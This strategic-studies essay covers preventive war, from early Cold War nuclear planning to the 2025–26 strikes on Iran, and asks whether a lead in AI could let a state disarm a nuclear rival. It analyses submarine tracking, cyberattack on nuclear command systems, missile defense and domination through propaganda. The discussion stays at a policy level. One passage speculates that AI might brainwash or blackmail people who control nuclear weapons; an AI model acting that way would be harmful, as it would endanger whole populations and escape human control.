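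Field also counts the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the advocates because of a talk he gave in London in November 1948. Russell saw three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. Scholars still argue over whether he was recommending the first or only ranking the three. In the preceding years he had wanted the West to threaten war so that Moscow would accept international control of atomic energy, hoping the threat would be enough.

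John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, more clearly favored attacking. As Field reconstructs his argument, the two sides faced a prisoner's dilemma that they would play only once. Attacking was the better choice whatever the other side did, and the Soviets could work this out too, so the only rational policy was to attack immediately. Field accepts this logic for selfish players who have some chance of disarming each other, but he concludes from the long peace that people are not that selfish or that rational.

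In Schelling's model of surprise attack, even a selfish government can prefer to wait, so the standoff was not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the United States should have attacked depended on what a victory would have been worth, and the planners' own studies of that were discouraging.

### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947. In 1949 it had many more, and a military committee studied what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. According to Gentile, the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will, and thought it might even unite the population behind the war. Pincher, the first plan for war with the Soviet Union, included a ground invasion in case bombing wasn't enough. An American president who started a preventive war might therefore have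 had to conquer and occupy the largest country in the world.

Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Stalin could probably have taken Paris in response to an American attack, even though he had no way to destroy an American city. The late 1940s are therefore a less clean test of how states treat a rival that cannot strike back than the American nuclear monopoly suggests. American bombers also depended on bases in Britain and elsewhere, and the allies who provided those bases would have risked invasion.

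The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), the secret policy review that called for a huge American military buildup, raised both the practical and moral objections to a surprise attack. It predicted that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

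It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered. Truman wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think war could stop war, but Gentile warns that he was reading the later doctrine of deterrence back into a period when planners mostly thought about winning. Evidence from the time is better. Forrestal would hardly have called a first strike "retaliation" if he had thought the plain description acceptable. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the State Department disowned the speech. When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, the air force chief removed him from his post. Officials could discuss preventive war in private but risked their careers by supporting it openly. Because there were also practical objections to preventive war, the moral objection was never tested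 against a war that looked easy to win.

The practical objections weakened after the Korean War began. The buildup that Truman ordered in late 1950 took about two years to shift the military balance, and by then he was about to leave office. Eisenhower inherited more than a thousand bombs, and the Soviet Union was still far behind but catching up. The historian Marc Trachtenberg calls the American lead in these years a "wasting asset". According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, he believes the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought.

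Eisenhower's advisers several times proposed threatening or starting a war before the Soviet Union could strike back. Field describes a committee under the retired general James Doolittle that in spring 1953 recommended giving Moscow two years to come to terms or risk global nuclear war. An air force study made a similar argument that August. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war soon. Eisenhower evidently considered the idea too, since he wrote to his secretary of state in September 1953 that duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment.

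Eisenhower still turned down each proposal, and in late 1954 he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. At a press conference that August, he had called such a war "an impossibility today". According to the transcript published by The American Presidency Project, he defined it as a quick police action to avoid a later catastrophe, and asked how anyone could have one that left several cities in ruins. His alternative, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, was to build up the free world until a Communist assault could not succeed. He had raised another objection in private that June, when he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and chaos from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

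Fear of retaliation was probably part of Eisenhower's reasoning, since the Soviets had tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 and could have hit some American cities. But his question about the Elbe and Vladivostok would have been just as good if the Soviets had had no bombs, because it was about the value of winning, where von Neumann's argument was weakest.

The temptation to strike first returned in 1961. The American Prospect (1994) reported that military and intelligence leaders presented first-strike plans to Kennedy that July, and that some of them apparently believed in a window of outright missile superiority. By September, according to Field, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only four operational intercontinental missiles. During the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen drew up a plan to destroy the Soviet nuclear force. He estimated that 5 to 13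 million Americans might still die, and warned that a few large bombs could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago.

Kaysen also played in Schelling's Berlin game that month. Schelling thought the prospect of about a million deaths was enough to frighten his players, and Kaysen's figures were well above that. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe. Kennedy's actions fit that conclusion, though his government was interested enough to have the plan drawn up.

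### China's bomb, 1963–64

In 1963, China had no nuclear weapons and no means of attacking the United States at home, but Kennedy expected its first nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that his administration seriously explored ways to stop it. Kennedy mused about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese facilities, and his officials studied air strikes, sabotage and a commando raid.

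In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs gave the Pentagon a list of options against China that ranged from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon. In the covering memo, Curtis LeMay, an air force general known for favoring bombing, called overt force unrealistic. He thought retaliation and escalation were likely if the United States acted alone. Soviet consent might determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese retreat.

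Kennedy therefore tried to get Soviet help. In July he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained. Two months later Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese wouldn't shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. After the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, he wanted no more plans based on wishful thinking.

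In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the first careful assessment of how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be and concluded that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. He expected China's leaders to stay cautious because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. The following April, in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Johnson (1964) estimated that a successful strike would put the program out of operation for four or five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to strike again under worse conditions.

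Johnson also doubted that American intelligence had found all the sites. A longer-lasting effect would require destroying the research laboratories and probably killing the scientists, but laboratories often look like any other building from the air. China might retaliate against Taiwan, and the political costs could be considerable. In terms of the simple attack rule from the formal models, Johnson thought the loss from waiting was small and an attack was unlikely to prevent it for long. McGeorge Bundy, still the national security adviser, complained that a summary of Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much".

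Johnson was right about the intelligence. American analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, and as late as August 1964 they expected no test before the end of the year. The bomb China exploded on October 16 used enriched uranium. The plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts believed was behind schedule, had been producing it since January. A sabotage team sent only to Baotou could have succeeded without delaying the test.

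A month earlier, on September 15, President Lyndon Johnson had approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than attack alone and unprovoked. The National Security Archive describes this as only a provisional decision against a strike, because the advisers still hoped for joint action with Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador dismissed that idea. Burr and Richelson think Johnson's main motive was to avoid a war with China, though he was also running for election as the peace candidate. Here again, the feared response was a large conventional war, and fear of Chinese nuclear weapons had little to do with the decision.

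### Soviet threats against China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union considered, or pretended to consider, the same attack. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. China had only a rudimentary nuclear force, and *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) finds little sign that nuclear weapons affected its decision to attack. Mao wanted to teach Moscow a lesson. China had started a fight with a country that could devastate it with nuclear weapons, so vulnerability doesn't reliably make a government careful.

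The Soviets answered with offers to negotiate and threats about what would happen if China refused. In June their bombers practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On August 18 a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Burr (2001), who published the American record of the lunch, identifies Davydov as a KGB officer and leaves open whether he was testing reactions to a real plan or trying to frighten Beijing.

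If Moscow meant to frighten Beijing, it succeeded. China had dismissed the threats in the spring, but took them seriously after the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a strike. Within weeks, China agreed to talks. Mao and other leaders then convinced themselves that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They left Beijing in October and put China's nuclear forces on full alert, which, as Gerson notes, no Chinese government has done before or since.

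American officials disagreed about how close the Soviets came to attacking China. The State Department put the chance of a strike at well under 50 percent, while Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. The department's analysts reasoned that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China would rebuild, and that an attack might start a long war. Chinese leaders had little confidence in their few nuclear weapons and relied on the prospect of such a war, fought with their enormous population and army, to deter a nuclear attack. This evidence comes from American and Chinese reasoning about what Moscow might do. Without better Soviet records, the episode is stronger evidence that nuclear threats can coerce a weak nuclear state than that anything deterred a planned attack.

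### Attacks before a window closed

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is the most worrying precedent. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer to make Japan give up its conquests in China and Indochina. Japan's chance of winning a war was already poor and would soon be hopeless. Japan's oil reserves would last perhaps two years, and Congress had approved a vast naval expansion in 1940. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944.

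Japan's leaders knew that the American economy was many times larger than theirs. They hoped to seize Southeast Asia's oil, fortify the Pacific and make the Americans tire of the war. The United States was capable of destroying Japanese cities, and by August 1945 it had burned dozens and dropped atomic bombs on two. But the destruction took years, and in 1941 Japan's leaders could still imagine that it wouldn't happen. They would have found a threat of immediate destruction much harder to dismiss.

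Israel faced far less danger when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. It wanted to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate, and all the Israeli aircraft returned. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid and Washington briefly delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft, but Israel could tolerate both. Whether the raid worked is still disputed, because Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium.

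Iran could hit back harder, though it too had no nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, claiming that the danger was imminent. American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, so by the definitions used here the attack was preventive. The timing also reflected Iranian weakness. Over the previous year, Israel had badly damaged both Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed to deter an Israeli attack. The United States joined the attack on June 22, bombing three nuclear sites. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, and Iran fired at an American base in Qatar after giving warning.

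In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time targeting its military and senior leaders. The second war had wider aims than stopping a nuclear program, so it is a less pure example of prevention. The two countries attacked even though they had seen how Iran retaliated in 2025.

Iran's response in 2026 included the first prominent wartime attacks on commercial data centers. On March 1 its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports structural damage, power failures and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence operations. Two researchers writing for the Modern War Institute add that the strikes disrupted banks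 and payment services, that a later attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and that Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf show that a fairly weak state can damage such buildings and is willing to do so in a war. Iran was retaliating for an earlier attack and trying to harm American companies and their customers, not to stop the United States from building a more advanced AI system. Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, where an attack would carry a much greater risk of escalation than one in the Gulf.

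### Who could hit back

The cases look more consistent when the comparison includes conventional as well as nuclear retaliation.

| Possible attacker and target | What the target could do in response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Overrun much of Western Europe | No attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1953–54 | Overrun Western Europe and hit some American cities with nuclear weapons | No attack |
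| United States and China, 1963–64 | Attack Taiwan or American bases in Asia, perhaps with Soviet help | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Fight a long land war and perhaps use a few nuclear weapons | Threats only |
| Japan and United States, 1941 | Little at first, overwhelming force within a few years | Attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Very little | Attack |
| Israel and United States against Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Fire missiles and drones at cities and bases | Attack |

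The United States twice held back from attacking rivals that had no nuclear weapons, so restraint did not require assured nuclear retaliation. But in each case of restraint the target could have started a very large war, while the targets that states did attack could not quickly do the attacker catastrophic harm. Preventive reasoning was common everywhere, but governments acted on it mostly when retaliation looked weak or distant.

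The risk of retaliation can't fully explain this pattern, because the targets that carried more risk were also harder to destroy. Osirak was one reactor. China's program was spread over several sites deep inland, and disarming the Soviet Union meant defeating a continental power. Governments may have held back from the harder attacks because they expected them to fail. American records from both 1949 and 1964 support this explanation, as they contain doubts about whether bombing would work.

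The moral objection is easier to see in Vietnam, where the United States had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a war already under way. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* quotes Bundy's recollection that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the American decision not to use them, although there were plenty of suitable targets. Bundy may have remembered his own side's conduct too favorably, but his account agrees with the crisis games in which players rejected nuclear weapons against opponents who had none.

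Seven rows are too few to support a statistical claim, and they aren't independent. The United States appears in five of them, and Bundy advised both Kennedy and Johnson. A longer list would include Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007, which fits the pattern, and the American decision not to bomb North Korea's reactor in 1994, when North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul. It would still contain no government that both feared permanent domination and faced certain nuclear retaliation if it attacked. Japan's leaders in 1941 feared permanent domination but did not face certain nuclear retaliation, and they chose a war they had good reason to expect to lose.

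## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

Governments have mostly launched preventive attacks on rivals that couldn't quickly do them catastrophic harm. If an AI lead could leave a nuclear power unable to do such harm, disarming China or Russia might come to look as safe as bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor did. Whether an AI lead could do this depends as much on submarines, mobile missile launchers and radar as on AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that AI experts aren't experts on nuclear deterrence, and that nuclear experts haven't necessarily kept up with AI.

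### What believers in a decisive lead expect

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of the claim in 2024. In the passages Amadori and colleagues quote, he expected armed forces without superintelligence to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He foresaw superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent had. He thought the winner could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

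In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the advocates' claims into four supposed capabilities, without endorsing any of them: military and cyber offense that no other state can resist, defenses that make their owner invulnerable even to a large nuclear attack, economic growth fast enough to shift the balance of world power, and information tools that can reprogram a rival's politics. Offense and defense might defeat retaliation directly. Growth and information control would leave the rival's missiles in place, so a state that relied on those two capabilities would have to dominate its rival without provoking it to fire.

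Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed recent case for the military route in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. For example, a defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop each $1 million missile loses the spending race, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile.

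Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating office work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. Even if AI made all of this work free, the companies' costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut also requires much cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale thinks would follow because component prices mostly cover research and testing too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. The argument is plausible for specialized electronics, but less so for rocket fuel, welding and launches.

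Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, describes the attack he thinks most feasible, a surprise strike in peacetime. In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons are in known silos, ports, airfields and truck garrisons. The attacker would have to hit all of these sites quickly, find the few submarines at sea, and intercept whatever it missed.

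### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The attacker has to find every missile submarine on patrol at the same moment, because one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines make very little noise compared with the ocean around them.

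AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that human analysts would miss, such as sounds, a steel hull's disturbance of the local magnetic field, and the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale proposes looking for the wakes with a large fleet of radar satellites and for the submarines themselves with lasers, which can reach down about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

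Each of these methods has gaps. The wakes show up only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear skies, and today's underwater drones can't operate for long or easily report back without revealing themselves. Complete coverage would also require placing sensors in waters where the rival can sabotage them.

The defender can jam signals, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep its real submarines close to home, where its other forces can protect them. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A navy could change its patrol routes within weeks and build decoys within months or a few years, though a new class of submarine can take more than a decade. The attacker's satellites and drones would also take years, and the defender could watch them being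 launched. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

The Cold War is a reason not to be too confident in this forecast. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, the Soviets were somewhat slow to adapt. A nuclear power can therefore go years without much of the protection its submarines are meant to provide, although he doubts that the United States ever came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

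Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide under bridges and in tunnels, and finding them is a task better suited to AI. Armed forces already collect more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and they have plenty of pictures of the trucks, some from parades in Beijing. An algorithm would only need to narrow down a truck's location enough for the attacker to cover the area with nuclear explosions.

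A missile truck last seen half an hour ago and traveling at 20 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of that sighting. If it drives twice as fast, the radius doubles and the attacker has four times the area to bomb, though roads limit where the truck can go. But if satellites see it every minute, even the faster truck can move less than a kilometer between sightings.

*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) lists other ways to protect the trucks, such as covering roads with netting, building decoys, cutting radio signals, and feeding false information into channels that American intelligence monitors. A country could do most of this within months, and none of it requires matching its rival's AI. The greater weakness may be that the trucks normally stay in their garrisons. Sending them out takes very little time, but the country has to order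 it before an attack, and its rival may see the dispersal as preparation for war.

### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker could also try to stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons. The American system for giving that order has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect missile launches, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack is the biggest uncertainty about this system and the most plausible way for AI to threaten it.

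For such an attack to work, hackers would have to enter several separate networks running different software, stay undetected, and disable them all at once. The disruption would then have to last until other forces had destroyed the weapons. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear war. It would have to practice on a model built from whatever its spies had learned.

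An attack on a country's leaders and command bunkers might not prevent nuclear retaliation, even if it killed the leaders. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where a direct nuclear hit probably wouldn't destroy them. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

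Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-warning system outright, but he expects AI to find flaws that attackers could use to confuse or delay it. Even a short delay could matter, because he estimates that a missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

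Fearon would respond by isolating nuclear networks more strictly from outside connections and by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He writes that he would be surprised if no such method could secure the communications, which is reasonable but not a technical demonstration. Codes can be printed quickly, but checking more than 150 systems for flaws would take longer, especially while governments are replacing analog equipment with digital. During that time, a rival with much better AI might find a serious flaw first and could exploit it without building anything a satellite could see. A sudden lead therefore looks most dangerous by this route.

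### Shooting down what survives

In Pimpale's longer version, missile defense makes the plan workable because it would catch the weapons that the first strike missed. Current defenses are nowhere near good enough to stop the hundreds of long-range missiles that Russia and China have. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against such missiles, and he gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile and their failures were unrelated, it would have a 96 percent chance of stopping any one missile. But it would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, with only a 63 percent chance of having stopped them all.

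Pimpale would add thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American plan to spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If AI cut that cost tenfold, the system would cost about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford. So missile defense may not always be too expensive.

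An opponent could make the task harder in the meantime. It could deploy decoys, which cost much less than interceptors, and stage misleading missile tests so that the rival's algorithms learned the wrong patterns. It could also attack the defensive satellites or use weapons that change course in flight. A country with far better AI might counter each of these, but building and launching 100,000 interceptors would take years, and other countries would see it happening.

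Fearon's simplest objection is that a nuclear bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. A country could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities before a war, perhaps along the routes that drug smugglers use. He points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. The country leading in AI would need a near-perfect defense of its ports and borders as well as its skies.

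The different parts of an attack reinforce one another, so none of them has to be perfect. Suppose each of the rival's warheads has a 5 percent chance of surviving the first strike, and each survivor has a 10 percent chance of getting through the defenses. Each warhead then has a 0.5 percent chance of reaching its target. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the size of the arsenal matters:

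| Warheads before the attack | Average number that land | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 300 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. But one surviving submarine would carry many warheads, so the chance that none would land and the chance that dozens would are both higher than the table suggests. One large warhead on a big city could kill about a million people, the loss that Schelling thought was enough to restrain his Berlin players. By that standard, even an attack this successful would be a bad gamble against 300 warheads.

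### Fearon's argument from complexity

A central point of Fearon's chapter is that a president considering an attack wouldn't have figures like these. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right, involving sensors, missiles, software and people. A national air traffic system is also enormously complicated, but its operators run it every day and learn from its failures, whereas a first strike happens once, against an enemy trying to make it fail. Simulations can't solve this problem, because they rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody can check beforehand. Fearon doesn't see how even AGI could give a reliable probability of success.

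He may overstate the case a little, since an attacker can test some parts of an attack separately. A navy that believes it is tracking a rival's submarines can check whether they return to port when it expects them, and it can practice shooting down its own missiles. But it can't rehearse destroying everything at once, or learn how many of the weapons it has been watching are decoys.

Fearon also tries to set limits on what any intelligence could do. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, a superintelligence can't know the result before the order goes out, because the information isn't available to it. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route the same way. Many future events depend on so many interactions that nobody could collect enough information to predict them. Fearon cites a 2025 working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND on how physics and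 the difficulty of certain computations limit superintelligence.

Geist makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, Geist argues that a perfect first strike would require combining data from many kinds of sensors to locate every weapon, and that results in theoretical computer science imply no computer could do this, perhaps not even a quantum computer. The defender can use decoys to make the problem as hard as it likes. AI can also help design the deception, so Geist thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that helps nuclear deterrence survive, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

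Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist, and there is good reason for caution. A proof that a problem is intractable usually concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, but an attacker might need only a good approximate answer to the one case it faces. The defender can try to make that case hard, but a real navy has a limited number of submarines, habits and decoys. Missing information is probably a more solid barrier than limited computing power, because a better computer can't find a submarine in the data if no sensor has recorded any trace of it.

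Fearon concedes that he isn't sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He compares unlimited speculation about AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go.

The two sides disagree mainly about methods of defeating retaliation that nobody has invented yet. Fearon and Winter-Levy can explain why each known method would probably fail, but they can't examine unknown ones. Believers in a decisive lead think a superintelligence would find some that work. They could be right, but their argument doesn't show whether a superintelligence would find a way to defeat retaliation before it found a better way to protect the ability to retaliate.

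### Small arsenals and imperfect strikes

Some scholars doubted that nuclear forces were safe from attack well before the current concern about AGI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* says that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and that they were still making the case seventeen years later. The warning matches the work of Keir Lieber of Georgetown and Daryl Press of Dartmouth. Pimpale notes that their 2006 account of how a disarming strike might work relies on several optimistic assumptions.

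Lieber and Press's 2017 work is more relevant here because it concerns weapons that already exist. It found that modern missiles are far more accurate than those of the Cold War. According to Pimpale, future improvements could let an attacker use much smaller warheads with little or no fallout, killing perhaps tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This would weaken a restraint separate from the fear of retaliation, the reluctance to kill millions. In the cyber experiment by Schneider and colleagues, teams that rejected nuclear weapons were often willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces by other means. Leaders might see a "small" nuclear strike as somewhere between those attacks and the nuclear use the teams rejected.

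The attacker also must decide how much damage it could accept. Many academics think a strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy has long favored reducing the damage even if some weapons get through, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A leader who takes this view needs a smaller technical advantage, though he would have to be desperate to start a war in which he expected to lose two cities.

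North Korea is Fearon's favorite example of a poor country that nuclear weapons protect, but its deterrent may also be the easiest to defeat. It has few warheads, a small territory and little ability to hide submarines in distant oceans. Against 30 warheads, the strike in the table would have an 86 percent chance of leaving the attacker unharmed. But North Korea can hit Seoul with conventional missiles, and China might intervene. Alliances complicate an attack on larger powers too. Britain and France have promised to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves, so a Chinese first strike might have to disarm all three.

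The technical case for a disarming strike is therefore weakest against the countries that matter most in the AI race. China is an intermediate case, with a far smaller nuclear force than Russia's but a much better chance of keeping up in AI.

### Whether countermeasures would come too late

Even excellent countermeasures can fail if a defender doesn't use them in time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few months, the leader's rival could be exposed for a time.

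Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike. A rival could put most of the cheap defenses in place sooner. It could keep more submarines at sea almost immediately and have thousands of decoys within a year or two. Expanding its missile force would take longer, and each new missile might cost more than the leading country would spend to counter it. Pimpale thinks the leading country's better research would also let it keep improving its methods faster than the rival could respond.

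The leader would also have to choose between a secret program and a stronger public one. A secret program would give the rival no reason to hurry, but one spy could expose it, and it couldn't include a hundred thousand interceptors in orbit unless the leader disguised them as something else. A public program might persuade the rival to give in without a war, which Pimpale counts as an advantage, but it would also give the rival years to adapt.

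An intelligence agency that used much better AI to analyze its existing satellite images could learn where a rival's missile trucks and submarines were without launching anything new, and the rival might never know. A sudden lead in analysis and hacking is therefore a more believable threat than a sudden lead in missile defense. But the attacker could still have no protection against the weapons it missed.

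The software may also arrive sooner than Pimpale assumed. He expected that in the early 2030s, AI systems would be able to complete tasks lasting several days on their own. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But satellites, factories and military training won't necessarily speed up at the same rate.

The attacker's leaders need time too. In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and be certain enough to risk the country on it. The system might be right, but the president would have no record of earlier first strikes to judge it by, and trusting it wrongly would lead to nuclear war.

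Keeping a deterrent secure in these conditions could make it more dangerous. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and officers with the authority to launch on their own can make mistakes that a president would have stopped. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, cited in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear states confident in that ability are less likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. So even if AI could not defeat retaliation, it could still cause a nuclear war by making governments doubt their ability to retaliate.

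### Domination without an attack

A state that can't disarm its rival might still hope to dominate it through wealth or propaganda, though wealth alone has a poor record. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the American economy is nearly 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants.

Fearon describes nuclear crises as auctions of risk, which favor the side that cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than Americans care about removing him, and getting richer wouldn't make Americans care more about Pyongyang. If the leader in AI demanded that a nuclear-armed rival disband its government, the rival could respond with nuclear threats or even a limited nuclear strike.

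The weaker state might still lose the auction. If the leader demanded only that its rival shut down its AI program, and believed its own survival depended on the shutdown, both sides would care enormously about the outcome and neither could count on the other to back down first. The leader could also make a series of smaller demands, none worth a nuclear war by itself.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 shows that nuclear weapons can do little against some kinds of defeat. The country had tens of thousands of warheads but still lost its empire and its political system, and then ceased to exist, because there was no attack to retaliate against. Dario Amodei, in an essay quoted by Amadori and colleagues, imagines democracies using AI to achieve an "eternal 1991". But the Soviet collapse didn't give the United States control over Moscow, and Russia's nuclear weapons later helped to keep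 American troops out of Ukraine. A rival might therefore stay in decline for a long time without ever submitting to the country that leads in AI.

Propaganda is harder to assess. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade most people in a country to believe whatever its owner wanted. If it could, he thinks little could stop it, and there might be no recognizable attack to retaliate against. He expects better propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead, much as social media has done. That could badly weaken a rival without giving anyone control of it, and an unstable nuclear power might be more dangerous than a stable one. Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, propaganda and hacking against nuclear states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

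### How large, how lasting and how far beyond deterrence

A large lead in AI is quite plausible. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and suspects that the leading laboratories remain closely matched because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. Tighter security could slow those leaks, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap. A large military lead is harder to get because a country would still have to run physical experiments, build factories and train soldiers. Mueller assumes that countries will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it into their armed forces.

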